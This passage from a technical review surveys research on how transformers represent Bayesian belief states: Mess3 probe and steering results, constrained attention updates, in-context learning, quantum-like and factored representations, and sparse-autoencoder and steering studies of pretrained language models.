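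This problem affects the Mess3 result less, because Shai and colleagues watched the probe error fall during training. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) repeated the experiment with 16 transformers and ten times as many training steps. The error kept falling, roughly as a power law, and the fractal grew sharper. Abdullah X stopped training once a network came within 0.02 nats (0.03 bits) per token of the best possible loss, perhaps before this finer structure could form.

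The improvement does not continue indefinitely. Farrugia-Roberts trained one network for 100 million steps, and its probe error began to rise somewhere past 30 million, then seemed to level off. He suggests that a transformer of finite size cannot express the exact Bayesian beliefs, so training may pass close to them before settling on a nearby representation that the network can express. A simple model of this idea reproduces the fall, rise and plateau in error but does not fit the measured curve in detail.

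The method a network learns may involve no step-by-step updating. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* that a transformer with one layer and one attention head was enough for a three-state HMM. Its attention went mostly to a few recent symbols, and its output weights nearly matched those of the best linear predictor that uses only the last eight symbols. Such a predictor adds up a contribution from each recent symbol instead of forming a belief and revising it. The total can come close to the right answer because old symbols hardly matter in a process like this. A good match with the beliefs therefore doesn't show how the network arrived at them.

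### Whether the network uses what the probe finds

Researchers test whether a network uses a representation by changing the represented belief and checking whether the output changes to match. In 2024, Shai and colleagues listed this question as untested.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, have since run the test on the original Mess3 network. They fitted an ordinary probe of the kind Shai and colleagues had used, then shifted the activations so that the probe would output a different belief. The network's predictions barely changed, because the probe had relied on directions that the network does not use.

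The cause lies in how least squares sets its weights. Along each principal direction of the activations, the weight is

w = cov / (var + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance of that direction with the belief, var is the variance of the activations along it, n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. An ordinary probe has λ = 0. If the activations hardly vary in some direction, even a trace of covariance with the belief then gives that direction an enormous weight. In the Mess3 network, a direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5 per cent of the probe's squared weight.

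Raising λ removes most of this effect. With λ = 0.1, the probe's mean squared error in reading the beliefs was about 40 times higher, but steering along its plane moved the predictions nearly as the update rule requires. The error after steering fell from 0.214 to 0.002. A method that chooses directions purely by their effect on the output did about equally well. The plane it found was within 29 degrees of the penalised probe's and almost at right angles to the ordinary probe's.

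So the network does use a representation of the belief, but the clean fractal came partly from directions that have no effect on its output. On the plane that does affect the output, the fractal is visibly distorted. Testing on fresh data would not have exposed the problem, because the ordinary probe still read beliefs more accurately there than the penalised one. Some distortion was perhaps to be expected, since the directions that drive the output must encode the logarithms of the probabilities, and taking logarithms bends the triangle.

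Emneby and colleagues intervened at the network's final normalisation step, after which the network does little more than turn the vector into scores. In Mess3, a plane that controls the next-symbol forecast at that point must look like a plane of beliefs. Their experiment shows that the output depends on this plane, but not that the network uses it to update one belief to the next. The updating has to happen in earlier layers, and *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) traces it to attention heads that add up a contribution from each earlier token.

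## How transformers compute and compress beliefs

Bayes' rule processes a string one symbol at a time because each belief depends on the one before it. An attention layer processes all positions at once and cannot pass a result along from one position to the next. Yet small transformers reach nearly the right beliefs. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues explain how in *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*.

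### Adding up evidence in parallel

An attention layer consists of one or more heads. At position d, a head computes a weight A(d,s) for every position s up to d, and a vector v(s) from the content of position s alone. It then adds the weighted sum

Σₛ A(d,s) v(s)

to the residual stream at d. The weights are never negative and add up to one. In the first layer, v(s) can depend only on one symbol and its place in the string, so the head can only add up separate contributions.

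Piotrowski and colleagues worked out what belief updating becomes under this restriction. Let π be the belief before any symbol, b(z) the belief of an observer who has seen only the symbol z, and T the matrix of transition probabilities between hidden states. If z appeared n steps ago and the observer knows nothing else, the belief is now b(z)Tⁿ. The constrained belief starts from π and adds the shift that each symbol would cause by itself:

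r = π + Σₛ [b(zₛ)Tᵈ⁻ˢ − π]

Their main example is a version of Mess3, the three-state process of the original experiment. Each symbol matches its state with probability 0.6, and at each step the process stays in its current state with probability 0.7 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. A single A changes the belief from equal thirds to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), a shift of about (0.27, −0.13, −0.13). Each step multiplies this shift by 0.55, because the process behaves as if it keeps its current state with probability 0.55 and otherwise draws a new one at random from all three. For the string AB, the constrained belief is equal thirds, plus 0.55 times the shift for A, plus the full shift for B, or about (0.35, 0.53, 0.13). Bayes' rule gives (0.32, 0.51, 0.17).

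The factor 0.55 is an eigenvalue of T, meaning that T multiplies certain vectors by 0.55 without changing their direction. For most processes, the influence of an old symbol is a sum of terms that fade as powers of the eigenvalues of T. For Mess3, the only eigenvalue apart from 1 is 1 − 3x, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. A single head can therefore compute the constrained belief if its vectors point towards the corners of a triangle, one for each symbol, and its weights fall with distance as (1 − 3x)ⁿ.

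The weights cannot follow this rule exactly and also add up to one at every position, but the vectors can compensate. At the second position, for example, the head divides its weight between only two positions, so the first gets an unusually large share. The theory implies that the first position's vector should be shorter by the same factor, and in the trained networks it was.

To test the theory, the researchers trained one-layer transformers on many versions of Mess3 and recorded their activations for every string of up to ten symbols. They plotted the activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. This method does not use the correct beliefs, so it avoids the overfitting that can make a probe's results look better than they are. After the attention layer, the activations formed a fractal close to the constrained beliefs and visibly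 different from the true ones. The perceptron layer then bent the fractal into nearly the correct shape. The vectors pointed to the corners of a triangle, and the attention weights depended almost entirely on distance and decayed at the calculated rate.

More impressive evidence comes from cases where the theory implies that one head should fail. When x is above 1/3, the eigenvalue is negative. At x = 1/2 the process never stays in the same state, so evidence that it was in the first state one step ago counts against that state now, while evidence from two steps ago counts in its favour. The contributions must be weighted by 1, −1/2, 1/4 and so on, but attention weights cannot be negative. Networks with one head did predict worse and had a distorted geometry. Networks with two heads solved the problem by using vectors pointing in opposite directions, so one head in effect subtracted.

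The fit was best when symbols matched their states with probability 0.2 to 0.6, and it worsened gradually outside that range. The original experiment used 0.85, with x = 0.05. At those settings the constrained belief is not a probability distribution, because after two As it assigns the first state a value of 1.29. The rest of the network therefore has more to correct. The theory also predicts the wrong sign for the network's initial vectors at the first two positions, and the researchers could not explain why.

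A larger gap is that the theory does not derive the perceptron layer's computation, which turns the constrained beliefs into nearly correct ones. Mess3 is also an easy case, because every past symbol loses influence at the same rate. In ordinary text, the relevance of an earlier word depends on the word and its surroundings, and a deep network can combine evidence over many layers. The theory makes a precise prediction that has been confirmed in small networks for one family of processes.

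### Working out which source produced the text

Each network above learned a single process, but a language model learns from many kinds of text. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) extends belief updating to this case. In-context learning is a model's ability to improve at a task using its prompt, with no change to its weights. The paper defines it more narrowly, as a drop in prediction loss when the context gets longer.

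On this definition, in-context learning follows from the training objective. The training loss is a sum over positions, and the lowest possible loss at each position is the entropy of that symbol given all the earlier ones. If the process is stationary, extra context cannot raise this entropy on average. Any network that minimises the loss, whatever its architecture, must therefore predict later symbols at least as well as earlier ones.

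This argument shows only that the loss cannot rise, but the theory of belief states gives the whole curve. Researchers can calculate it by tracking how probability spreads over the belief states as symbols arrive and averaging the uncertainty about the next symbol. During training, the losses of small transformers converged on the calculated curves for the golden mean process, where the curve reaches its minimum after one symbol, and the even process, where it falls exponentially.

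The curves change when the data are non-ergodic, which here means that each sequence comes entirely from one of several sources. Simplex gives the example of training text drawn from Reddit, Wikipedia and Python code. An observer must infer both which source produced the text and which hidden state that source is in.

A minimal example is a bag of 29 coins with different biases. The first lands heads with probability 1/30, the second with probability 2/30, and so on up to 29/30. Each training sequence consists of repeated tosses of one coin drawn at random from the bag. Suppose a fully trained network is given tosses of the fifteenth coin, which is fair. Before the first toss, it should give heads a probability of 1/2, so its expected loss is 1 bit, the minimum for a fair coin. If the first toss is heads, the coins biased towards heads become more likely, and the predicted probability of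 another head rises to 0.66. But the coin is fair, so the expected loss rises to 1.07 bits. It reaches about 1.09 bits after three tosses, then slowly falls back towards 1 as evidence builds up that the coin is roughly fair.

So a perfectly trained network's loss rises at first on a sequence from its own training distribution. The inference behind this is still correct, because it reduces the network's loss on most of the other coins. Training on more coins makes the temporary rise larger and the recovery slower, both in the calculation and in trained transformers. A model's in-context performance on one task therefore depends on the other tasks in its training data.

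With a very large number of coins whose biases are evenly spaced, the best estimate of the probability of heads after k heads in ℓ tosses is (k + 1)/(ℓ + 2). Averaged over all the coins, the expected loss then exceeds its eventual value by about 1/(2ℓ) nats, so doubling the context halves the excess. The loss of language models also falls roughly as a power of the context length. This agreement is weak evidence that the cause is the same, because nested grammatical structure can produce a power law even with a single source, as the paper acknowledges. The transformers fit the curve at the first few positions only when a special token marked the start of each sequence.

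The same idea suggests a purpose for induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. In the toy data, half the sequences are about a Mr. Dursley and half about a Mr. Wonka, with filler words in between. The first time "Mr." appears, either name may follow. After that, copying the earlier name is always right, because the name has identified the source. When transformers learned this, their loss dropped suddenly, a pattern other researchers had linked to induction heads. A recurrent network showed a similar drop and reached almost the same final loss, although it has no attention and so cannot form an induction head. This suggests that the data determine what a network has to infer, while the architecture determines how it does so.

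Simplex extends the idea to personas, suggesting that a prompt's style shifts a model's beliefs about what kind of person is writing. This is plausible, but the experiments with coins and names did not test it.

A more important limitation for safety is that all of this applies only to sequences that could have occurred in training. If a context has zero probability under the training distribution, a network can respond to it in any way without affecting its training loss. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) makes the similar point that the analysis of an ideal learner does not predict how a network will treat held-out sequences. It proposes that transformers can generalise if they represent similar belief states similarly. This hypothesis is about architecture and does not follow from optimal prediction.

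### Beliefs that do not fit in a simplex

So far, each belief has been a list of probabilities for hidden states, which is a point in a simplex. A residual stream vector doesn't have to lie in a simplex, because its entries can be any real numbers.

A generalised hidden Markov model has a starting vector η, a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ for each symbol x and a fixed vector 1. Like an HMM, it gives a string w the probability ηT⁽ʷ⁾1, but the numbers in its vectors and matrices need not be probabilities, and some may be negative. The only requirement is that the probabilities of strings are never negative and, for strings of each length, add up to one. The update rule is the same as for an HMM, and the updated vector still determines the probability of every possible future, but it may no longer describe uncertainty about which state is the real one.

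Quantum systems provide examples. A classical bit has two states of certainty, 0 and 1, while a qubit, the unit of quantum memory, has a continuous range of them. These form the surface of a ball, and the points inside the ball are states of uncertainty. Repeatedly measuring a qubit and recording the results produces an ordinary string of symbols. For some measurements, no HMM with finitely many states can generate strings with the same probabilities. A small generalised HMM can also generate some processes that no finite quantum system can. Physicists call the theories behind these processes "post-quantum". The theories generalise the mathematics of quantum mechanics and do not describe any known physical system.

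In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) tested whether networks learn such compact descriptions. They designed the Bloch Walk process, which has four symbols and needs one qubit of memory. Beliefs about the process lie in a disc, a flat slice through the ball. At the centre, all four symbols have probability 1/4. From there, a 0 moves the belief up by 0.27 of the radius and raises the probability of another 0 to 0.269. A 1 moves it down by the same amount, a 2 right and a 3 left. Two coordinates are enough to track the belief exactly, whereas a classical model would need infinitely many states.

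They trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network on eight-symbol strings from this process and three others, then fitted linear probes to the combined activations of all layers. To check the geometry, they compared the angles between pairs of beliefs that the probes recovered with the angles between the true beliefs. They also did this for the beliefs of a classical approximation that remembers only the last three symbols.

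| Process | Smallest finite model | R² for the beliefs of that model | R² for the classical approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | HMM with three states | 0.99–1.00 | 0.50–0.88 |
| Bloch Walk | One qubit | 0.99–1.00 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Moon | Post-quantum model with three dimensions | 0.99–1.00 | 0.36 |

The figures cover transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. Untrained networks fitted the true beliefs much worse, so the geometry came from training.

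The classical approximation's poor fit probably has more to do with its three-symbol memory than with the difference between classical and quantum processes, since it also did badly on Mess3, which is a classical process. A small HMM trained to imitate the Bloch Walk process might have been a stronger alternative.

The objection to the original Mess3 result also applies here. In the Bloch Walk process, the belief's vertical position in the disc is proportional to the difference between the probabilities of 0 and 1, and its horizontal position is proportional to the difference between the probabilities of 2 and 3. A network that linearly represented only the next-symbol probabilities would therefore also represent the whole disc.

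The fourth process, FRDN, is a better test in this respect. It has only two symbols, but its beliefs vary in three dimensions, so the odds for the next symbol cannot determine them. Riechers and colleagues report that every type of network represented these beliefs too. However, FRDN starts afresh after one of its symbols, so strings of up to eight symbols lead to at most 16 different beliefs. A probe on 256 activations could fit so few points fairly easily.

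This does not make an ordinary network a quantum computer. The network can represent one qubit by storing a few real numbers, to the precision its hardware allows, but the number it must store can quadruple with each extra qubit. The paper estimates that imitating a quantum computer with the 4,000 error-corrected qubits needed to break common encryption would take at least 2⁴⁰⁰¹ − 2 neurons, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

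Under the original theory, an interpretability researcher would look for the simplex of the smallest HMM that generates the data. If a smaller generalised HMM exists, the beliefs may instead form a disc or another curved shape, with no corners that correspond to definite states of the world. A researcher looking only for simplices would miss such a shape.

### Splitting a belief into parts

Generalised HMMs save dimensions for some unusual processes. A more common problem is that the world contains many things at once, and a joint belief about all of them takes up many dimensions. Five hidden variables with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations. A belief over these combinations varies in 242 dimensions, because the probabilities must add up to one. Five separate beliefs, one for each variable, vary in only 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions.

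Separate beliefs discard any correlation between the variables. *Transformers learn factored representations*, by Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, works out when this does no harm. Suppose a process consists of N parts, or factors. The factors are conditionally independent if the matrix for every token x is a tensor product of smaller matrices, one for each factor:

T⁽ˣ⁾ = T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ T₂⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ … ⊗ T_N⁽ˣ⁾

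Every entry of the large matrix is therefore a product of one entry from each small matrix. For ordinary HMMs, once an observer has seen the token, what one factor does gives no further information about what the others do. The factors can still influence one another through their outputs. For example, the second factor's rules may depend on what the first factor emits, as long as the token reveals that output.

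Under this condition, a belief that starts as a product of separate beliefs remains one after every token. For two factors, the reason is a standard identity for tensor products:

(η₁ ⊗ η₂)(T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ T₂⁽ˣ⁾) = η₁T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ η₂T₂⁽ˣ⁾

Each factor's belief can therefore be updated without reference to the others. The paper's main theorem adds that a linear map takes these product beliefs to a representation with a separate, perpendicular subspace for each factor, and loses no information. Consider two factors with two states each, and let p and q be the probabilities that each is in its first state. The joint belief is

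(pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q, (1 − p)(1 − q))

Adding the first two entries gives p, and adding the first and third gives q. Multiplying p or 1 − p by q or 1 − q recovers each entry of the joint belief. These beliefs form a curved surface inside a tetrahedron in the joint representation, but fill a flat square in the factored one.

The theorem shows that the compact representation is sufficient, but a large enough network could still use the joint one. To find out which one transformers learn, the researchers built data from five independent factors, three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks. Each combination of the five outputs became one token. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations, and a start-of-sequence marker brings the vocabulary to 433. The transformer received only the token numbers, with no indication that a token such as 347 stood for five outputs.

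Linear probes recovered the beliefs for all five factors. The researchers then counted how many dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the activations. The count began at around 100, fell sharply early in training and settled at about 10 or 11. By this measure, the factored representation needs 10 dimensions, while the joint representation needs about 135 of its 242 because some directions hardly vary. Transformers with a 480-dimensional residual stream, large enough for the joint representation, also learned the factored one. So did a transformer trained on a chain of factors in which each depended on those before it.

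The subspaces were nearly perpendicular. When the researchers varied one factor at a time, the separate dimension counts added up to 14, while all the variation together occupied 12. The division was already present in the vectors the network assigns to tokens before its first layer. Recurrent networks separated the factors less sharply, and one with 64 dimensions settled into using about 16.

This may be partly because a transformer's final vector must contain the logarithms of the token probabilities in linear form. For independent factors, the probability of a token is a product, so its logarithm is a sum with one term for each factor. Here, these sums vary in at most 12 dimensions, two for each Mess3 process and three for each Bloch Walk. Even a network with no general tendency to factor would need only about 12 dimensions at its final layer. According to the paper, a factor's belief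 and the odds for its next output also determine each other in these processes, so the experiment does not test how networks store information that matters only later.

### When the data do not factor

The researchers next added noise by swapping each token for a different random token with probability ε. This links the factors, because an observer cannot tell whether a token is genuine. If later evidence suggests that the first factor never produced its part of the token, the whole token was probably noise, so the observer should trust it less as evidence about the second factor too. Five separate beliefs cannot express this connection, so a factored representation now loses some accuracy.

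At every noise level up to ε = 0.5, the transformers still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. When ε was 0.05 or below, the activations stayed near 10 dimensions. With more noise, they slowly spread into additional dimensions as the transformers' predictions improved. Even at ε = 0.5, the final distribution of variance looked more like the factored prediction than the joint one.

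*Transformers learn factored representations* interprets this as a built-in preference for factoring, even at the expense of prediction. The noisy experiment is better evidence for this than the noiseless one, because with noise the logarithm of a token's probability is no longer an exact sum over factors. But randomly replacing tokens is a fairly mild way to break independence, so a sum may still be a good first approximation, and training often finds the structure that reduces the loss fastest before it refines the rest. If so, the networks factor early because the data nearly factor, and the same transformers might behave differently on data whose parts interact strongly.

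Size is another reason to think that large models have to do something similar. A joint belief about only 20 variables with three states each would need about 3.5 billion dimensions, far more than any residual stream has, while separate beliefs about each variable would need 40 in total. Ordinary text depends on many more than 20 variables, so a language model cannot represent a full joint belief about them, and the paper predicts strong pressure on the largest models to factor their beliefs.

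If large models represent separate factors in separate subspaces, researchers could study a model one small subspace at a time, and perhaps change one belief without disturbing the rest. But the argument from size does not show which variables a model separates, or that they match concepts people would recognise. A model with limited space may also ignore real correlations between factors, which would make its predictions wrong where those correlations matter. In the experiments, the researchers could find each subspace because they had built the factors themselves. For a model trained on ordinary text, they would need a method for finding the subspaces from the activations alone.

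## Belief states in language models and the methods of interpretability

Interpretability researchers already have methods for decomposing activations without knowing in advance what they represent. But these methods rest on different assumptions from computational mechanics, so using them to look for belief states in a language model takes some care.

### Directions, circuits and simplices

Much of interpretability starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Projecting an activation onto the direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activation pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. In the strong version, every activation h is approximately a sum

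h ≈ Σ αᵢφᵢ

of feature directions φᵢ with strengths αᵢ. In the weak version, only some concepts work like this. The evidence favours the weak version, because linear probes and steering succeed for many concepts but some representations are curved or involve several interacting subspaces. SAEs add the assumption that only a few features are active at once.

Other researchers look for circuits. A circuit is a part of the network's computation, such as a few attention heads and the connections between them, that accounts for a particular behaviour. Researchers usually choose a behaviour, collect examples of it, and then search for the smallest set of components that reproduces it.

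Computational mechanics starts from the data instead, so researchers know which shape to look for before they examine any network.

A belief over three states fits the formula above. If the network represents it linearly, the activation contains b₁v₁ + b₂v₂ + b₃v₃, where the b's are the probabilities and the v's are the corners of the triangle. But all three probabilities are often above zero, in which case the sum is not sparse. Suppose the corners lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart and equally far from the centre, so equal amounts of the three cancel out. An SAE that has learned exactly these directions can rewrite the belief (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) as 0.4 of the first and 0.3 of the second, with the third switched off, because this gives the same vector with fewer active directions. The reconstruction is perfect, but anyone reading the SAE's output would see two separate features and miss that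 they belong to a probability distribution in which the third state has a 10 per cent chance.

An SAE can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, and researchers have used SAEs to extract millions of features from large models. According to Barez and colleagues, however, a specific feature can absorb a general one, which then fails to fire where it should, and training the same SAE from a different random start can produce different features. Belief-state theory has a more basic limitation, since it requires a description of the process that generates the data, and nobody has one for English. The theory also doesn't specify which components of the network do the calculation. In the Mess3 transformers, researchers knew from the theory what quantity to look for, but they had to study the attention heads to find out how the networks computed it.

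Researchers testing the theory have borrowed nearly all their tools from interpretability. They use linear probes and principal component analysis to find shapes in a network's activations, and sparse autoencoders to search when they do not know the hidden states. To check that the network uses what they have found, they steer it or patch it (replace an activation with one from a different input).

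*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) criticises both approaches. It argues that the search for circuits works at the wrong level, because it treats low-level components as the variables of a high-level explanation. It also argues that epsilon-machines are a special case of causal abstraction, a framework in which a valid explanation has to predict the effects of interventions. The second criticism seems fair for networks, since causal states are defined only in terms of prediction.

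### Searching a language model for simplices

In April 2026, Matthew Levinson, an independent researcher supported by Simplex, tried to find belief geometries in a large model without knowing its hidden variables. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, he examined layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters. He started from an existing SAE with 16,384 directions, about 68 of which are active on an average token.

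He first grouped directions that lie near a common low-dimensional subspace, since such directions may together describe one variable. He did this twice, with 512 groups and with 768. For each candidate group, he isolated its contribution to the activations on web text and trained a small network to express each point as a mixture of a few extreme points, the vertices of a simplex. He looked for the number of vertices beyond which adding more hardly reduced the error. He ignored fits with two vertices, because a line segment is no different from an ordinary linear feature. This left 13 groups, 11 with three vertices and two with four.

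Levinson had first tried the method on a small transformer whose training data combined three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks. The method recovered all five, with R² values from 0.31 to 0.89 and a mean of 0.61. As a control on the Gemma results, he sorted the SAE directions into random groups, and only three of these passed the same geometric screening.

A triangle among the activations need not represent a belief. Several SAE directions can each cover a different region of a range of contexts and together span a triangle, even though mixtures of its vertices mean nothing. Levinson calls this a tiling artefact. If a triangle is such an artefact, the best single SAE direction should predict the next token as well as the position in the triangle does. To test this, he fitted linear models to predict the log-probabilities of the 50 tokens whose probabilities varied most, first from the position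 in the triangle and then from each SAE direction alone. He ran the test separately on points near the vertices and on points in the interior, where a real mixture should matter most.

Five of the 13 clusters passed at least once. Two passed on both sets of points, one passed only near the vertices, and two passed only in the interior. A table caption in the paper says that one of the null clusters passed in the interior, but the table's numbers and the main text indicate that none did.

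Even if none did, the contrast is weak evidence. If the five passes had been distributed at random among the 16 clusters, there would have been about a 29 per cent chance that all three null clusters failed. Two of the null clusters also contained 47 and 51 directions, compared with at most 26 in any real cluster, so the position in their simplex had to outperform more rivals. The test also favours the simplex, because a position in a triangle consists of two independent numbers and each rival direction supplies only one. A cluster containing two unrelated features could therefore pass without representing a mixture of anything.

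Levinson next steered the model towards each vertex and checked whether its text changed to match. One language model wrote descriptions of the vertices from examples, and another judged whether the steered text fitted the description of the target vertex. Eight real clusters had clear enough descriptions to qualify. Seven scored between 0.118 and 0.356, which is below the highest null cluster score of 0.358. The eighth scored 0.419. It had also passed the prediction test near its vertices, which makes it the only cluster where the prediction and steering results agree. The other four clusters that passed the prediction test did not qualify for steering.

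The vertices of this one cluster seem to correspond to grammatical person. However, the judge could hardly recognise second-person text even without steering, and the steering effect came mainly from moving between the first and third person. Position inside the triangle had no predictive value, with a mean R² of −0.003 compared with 0.093 for the best single direction. The remaining structure looks more like a line between two poles, the kind of shape Levinson had excluded at the start. He presents the results as preliminary and argues that confirming them would require text whose hidden variables have known values.

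### Planting a hidden variable in text

Alexandru-Iulius Jerpelea of Columbia University made such a text himself for *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, published in August 2026. He had the language model Gemma-2-2B write ordinary documents while he steered it at each token along one of eight unrelated SAE directions. A Markov chain with eight states arranged in a ring determined the direction. At each token, the chain stayed in its current state with probability 0.95 and moved to each of the two neighbouring states with probability 0.025, so it spent about 20 tokens in a state on average. He then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters, the student, on about 100 million tokens of the text, without giving it any information about the steering.

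Because Jerpelea controlled the chain and could run the teacher under each kind of steering, he could apply Bayes' rule exactly. For each of the eight states, the teacher's output gives the probability of the token that came next, and these probabilities show how much the token favours one state over another. An ideal observer with this information names the current state correctly 76 per cent of the time. A linear probe on the student's best layer was correct 58 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent for random guessing, and matched the observer's probabilities with an R² of 0.49.

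Most of this does not depend on the ring, because the steering alters the text enough for a network to guess the state from recent tokens alone. To measure this effect, Jerpelea trained a control network on text steered with the same eight directions, but with a chain that could jump from any state to any other. On the ring documents, a probe on the control reached an R² of 0.41. He attributes the remaining 0.08 to the student having learned which transitions are possible. In support of this, the two networks did equally well before the first change of state in each document, where knowing the transitions does not help.

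He also looked at the arrangement of the states themselves, as distinct from beliefs about them. When he averaged the student's activations over the tokens in each state, the eight averages formed a ring in the right order. But the previous state is always a neighbour on the ring, so any trace of earlier tokens would pull each average towards its neighbours and could produce a ring by itself. He therefore repeated the analysis using only tokens from before the first change of state. The ring disappeared from the two main directions of variation but remained in others. There, a circle with the states in their true order explained 38 per cent of the variance among the averages, more than a circle in any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In both control networks, the true order ranked near the middle.

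This is better evidence than Levinson's, because Jerpelea knew the right answer and the student could have learned the ring's order only from the text. It also suggests why large models arrange some concepts, such as the days of the week, in circles. But the text is only roughly natural (one sample includes "As L3 urea writes"), and probes and averages cannot show whether the student uses its beliefs to make predictions.

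### Beliefs in pretrained models

Researchers also know the right answer when they give a pretrained language model a sequence from a known process and let it learn the pattern from the prompt. Dai and colleagues tested 12 models of up to eight billion parameters on sequences from 75 HMMs. As the prompts grew longer, the models' predictions generally approached those of an ideal observer who knew the HMM. In Qwen-3-1.7B, a linear probe recovered a noisy version of the fractal that Shai and colleagues had found in small transformers.

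They restricted their probes to the directions along which the activations vary most, which should avoid the fault in the original Mess3 probe. They then patched in the activation from a second sequence and checked whether the prediction shifted to match that sequence's hidden state. In Qwen, it usually did. But for an HMM that changed state slowly, patching failed in the first three layers even when they replaced the whole activation vector, although the probe already recovered the belief well there. In OLMo-2-1B, which predicted the sequences poorly, the probe scored well but patching failed altogether.

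Dai and colleagues conclude that the models do not do optimal step-by-step updating. Patching had the strongest effect when they used the estimates of a simple predictor that uses only a window of recent symbols, the same kind of method they had found in their one-layer transformer. A recognisable simplex can therefore appear in a model that predicts by a cruder method.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), researchers probed language models that had learned to imitate a Bayesian assistant, which infers a user's flight preferences over several rounds. The probes found beliefs consistent with the assistant's but could not show whether those beliefs affected the models' predictions.

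Beliefs about continuous quantities can form curves in a model's activations. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the distribution. The activations for means between 300 and 700 lay along a smooth curve, and those for different spreads lay along another. In one test, the mean changed from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The centre of the model's forecast moved quickly, but the forecast also widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again.

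The researchers then tried to steer the model's forecast from a mean of 300 to 500 by moving its activations towards those for 700. Moving them in a straight line made the forecast much too wide, while following the curve kept its width roughly right. They conclude that single directions often describe a model's beliefs poorly.

Belief-state theory suggests another interpretation of the straight line. The midpoint between two beliefs in a simplex represents uncertainty about which of them is right. An observer who thinks means of 300 and 700 are equally likely, each with a standard deviation of 100, should forecast a mean of 500 with a standard deviation of 224. The wide forecast may represent a mixture of the two beliefs, similar to the uncertainty the model showed after the switch. If so, the forecast should have two peaks, one near 300 and one near 700.

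*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The average activations for the seven answers formed a loop. So did the model's output probabilities, because it gave most of the remaining probability to neighbouring days. Distances along the two loops correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances between the activations. Steering the activations around the loop moved the probability through the days in order, while steering them in a straight line made it jump between non-adjacent days. This is strong evidence that the shape affects the output. However, the researchers fitted the loop to the activations afterwards, whereas the belief-state experiments began with a shape calculated from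 the data.

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to ordinary reading. They stopped a language model after each sentence of a story and asked it to rate the story from 0 to 10 on emotions such as happiness, sadness and fear. Linear probes could predict the ratings from activations on the story text alone. Distances between emotions in activation space correlated with distances in the ratings at 0.92, and the correlation for genres was 0.89. Steering towards an emotion shifted the ratings as expected.

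These results show that the model keeps a usable record of a story's mood, but they are a loose test of belief-state theory. The model produced the ratings itself, so there is no correct belief to compare them with. A happiness rating of 5 is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the story is definitely mildly happy or that it has an even chance of being happy.

### Cases missing from the training data

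A model could match the ideal beliefs perfectly on its training data and still depart from them on other data. Amir Mohammadpour and Michael Franke tested this directly in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (September 2026). Their data consist of groups of three tokens, one for a cause and two for its effects, in random order. The cause is equally likely to be positive or negative, and each effect matches it with probability p. If p is 0.8, one positive effect makes the odds of a positive cause 4 to 1, and two make them 16 to 1. If the effects disagree, the odds are even.

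The networks learned three versions of the task, each with its own tokens and its own value of p. In one version, Mohammadpour and Franke withheld every case in which the network would have to predict the cause after seeing both effects. They point out that the analysis of an ideal predictor implies nothing about these cases.

The 45 trained networks, each with only 4,051 parameters, generalised, but imperfectly. When both effects agreed, the networks favoured the right cause but not strongly enough. Attention roughly averaged the vectors for the two effects, leaving a coordinate that encoded the direction of the evidence but not its amount. Averaging two different vectors also produces a shorter one, and the network's final normalisation step magnifies shorter vectors more, which strengthened the prediction when there were two pieces of evidence. In the withheld cases, the vectors shrank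 only about 67 per cent as much as in the other versions, so the magnification was too weak.

The networks used this coordinate. When Mohammadpour and Franke shifted it, the predictions for the cause and for an effect still to come changed together, nearly as Bayes' rule requires. So the networks' behaviour in the new cases followed from a mechanism they had learned on the old ones. Researchers could understand that mechanism by studying the networks, but could not have derived it from the data. The same is probably true of large models in unfamiliar situations, though their mechanisms are much harder to trace.

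### Whether this has found anything relevant to safety

So far, nobody appears to have used belief geometry to discover a safety-relevant property of a large model. The hidden variables in these studies are things like grammatical person, the mood of a story and the average of a list of numbers.

Simpler methods have come closer. Barez and colleagues cite work that found a single direction for steering a model towards or away from refusing requests, though they warn that this direction may not fully capture how the model represents refusal. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) covers research that applies probes and steering directly to safety problems, including an audit of language models for hidden objectives. It estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people work on this.

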